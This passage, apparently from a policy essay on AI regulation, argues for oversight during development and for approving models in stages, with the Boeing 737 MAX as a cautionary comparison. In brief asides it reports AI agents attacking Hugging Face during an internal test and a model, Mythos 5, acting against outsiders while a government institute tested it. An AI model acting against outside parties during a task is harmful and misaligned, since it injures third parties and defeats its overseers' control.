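- Some of the danger comes earlier. Singhal cites METR's argument that tests shortly before release are inadequate because risks also arise during development and internal use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a test inside OpenAI.
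- Official testers can cause incidents too. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders while a government institute was running it.

The authority would also need its own experts. The government set the safety standards for the 737 MAX, but the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of approving the aircraft under them. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

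Approving general-purpose AI in stages, as San Francisco's transport authority has proposed for robotaxis, would ease some of these problems. A developer could begin with a safety review before large training runs, then release the model to a limited number of customers, and open it to everyone only if serious incidents stayed below a rate the regulator had set in advance. To calculate the incident rate, the regulator would need to know how many tasks the model had carried out, which developers could report without revealing how the model works.
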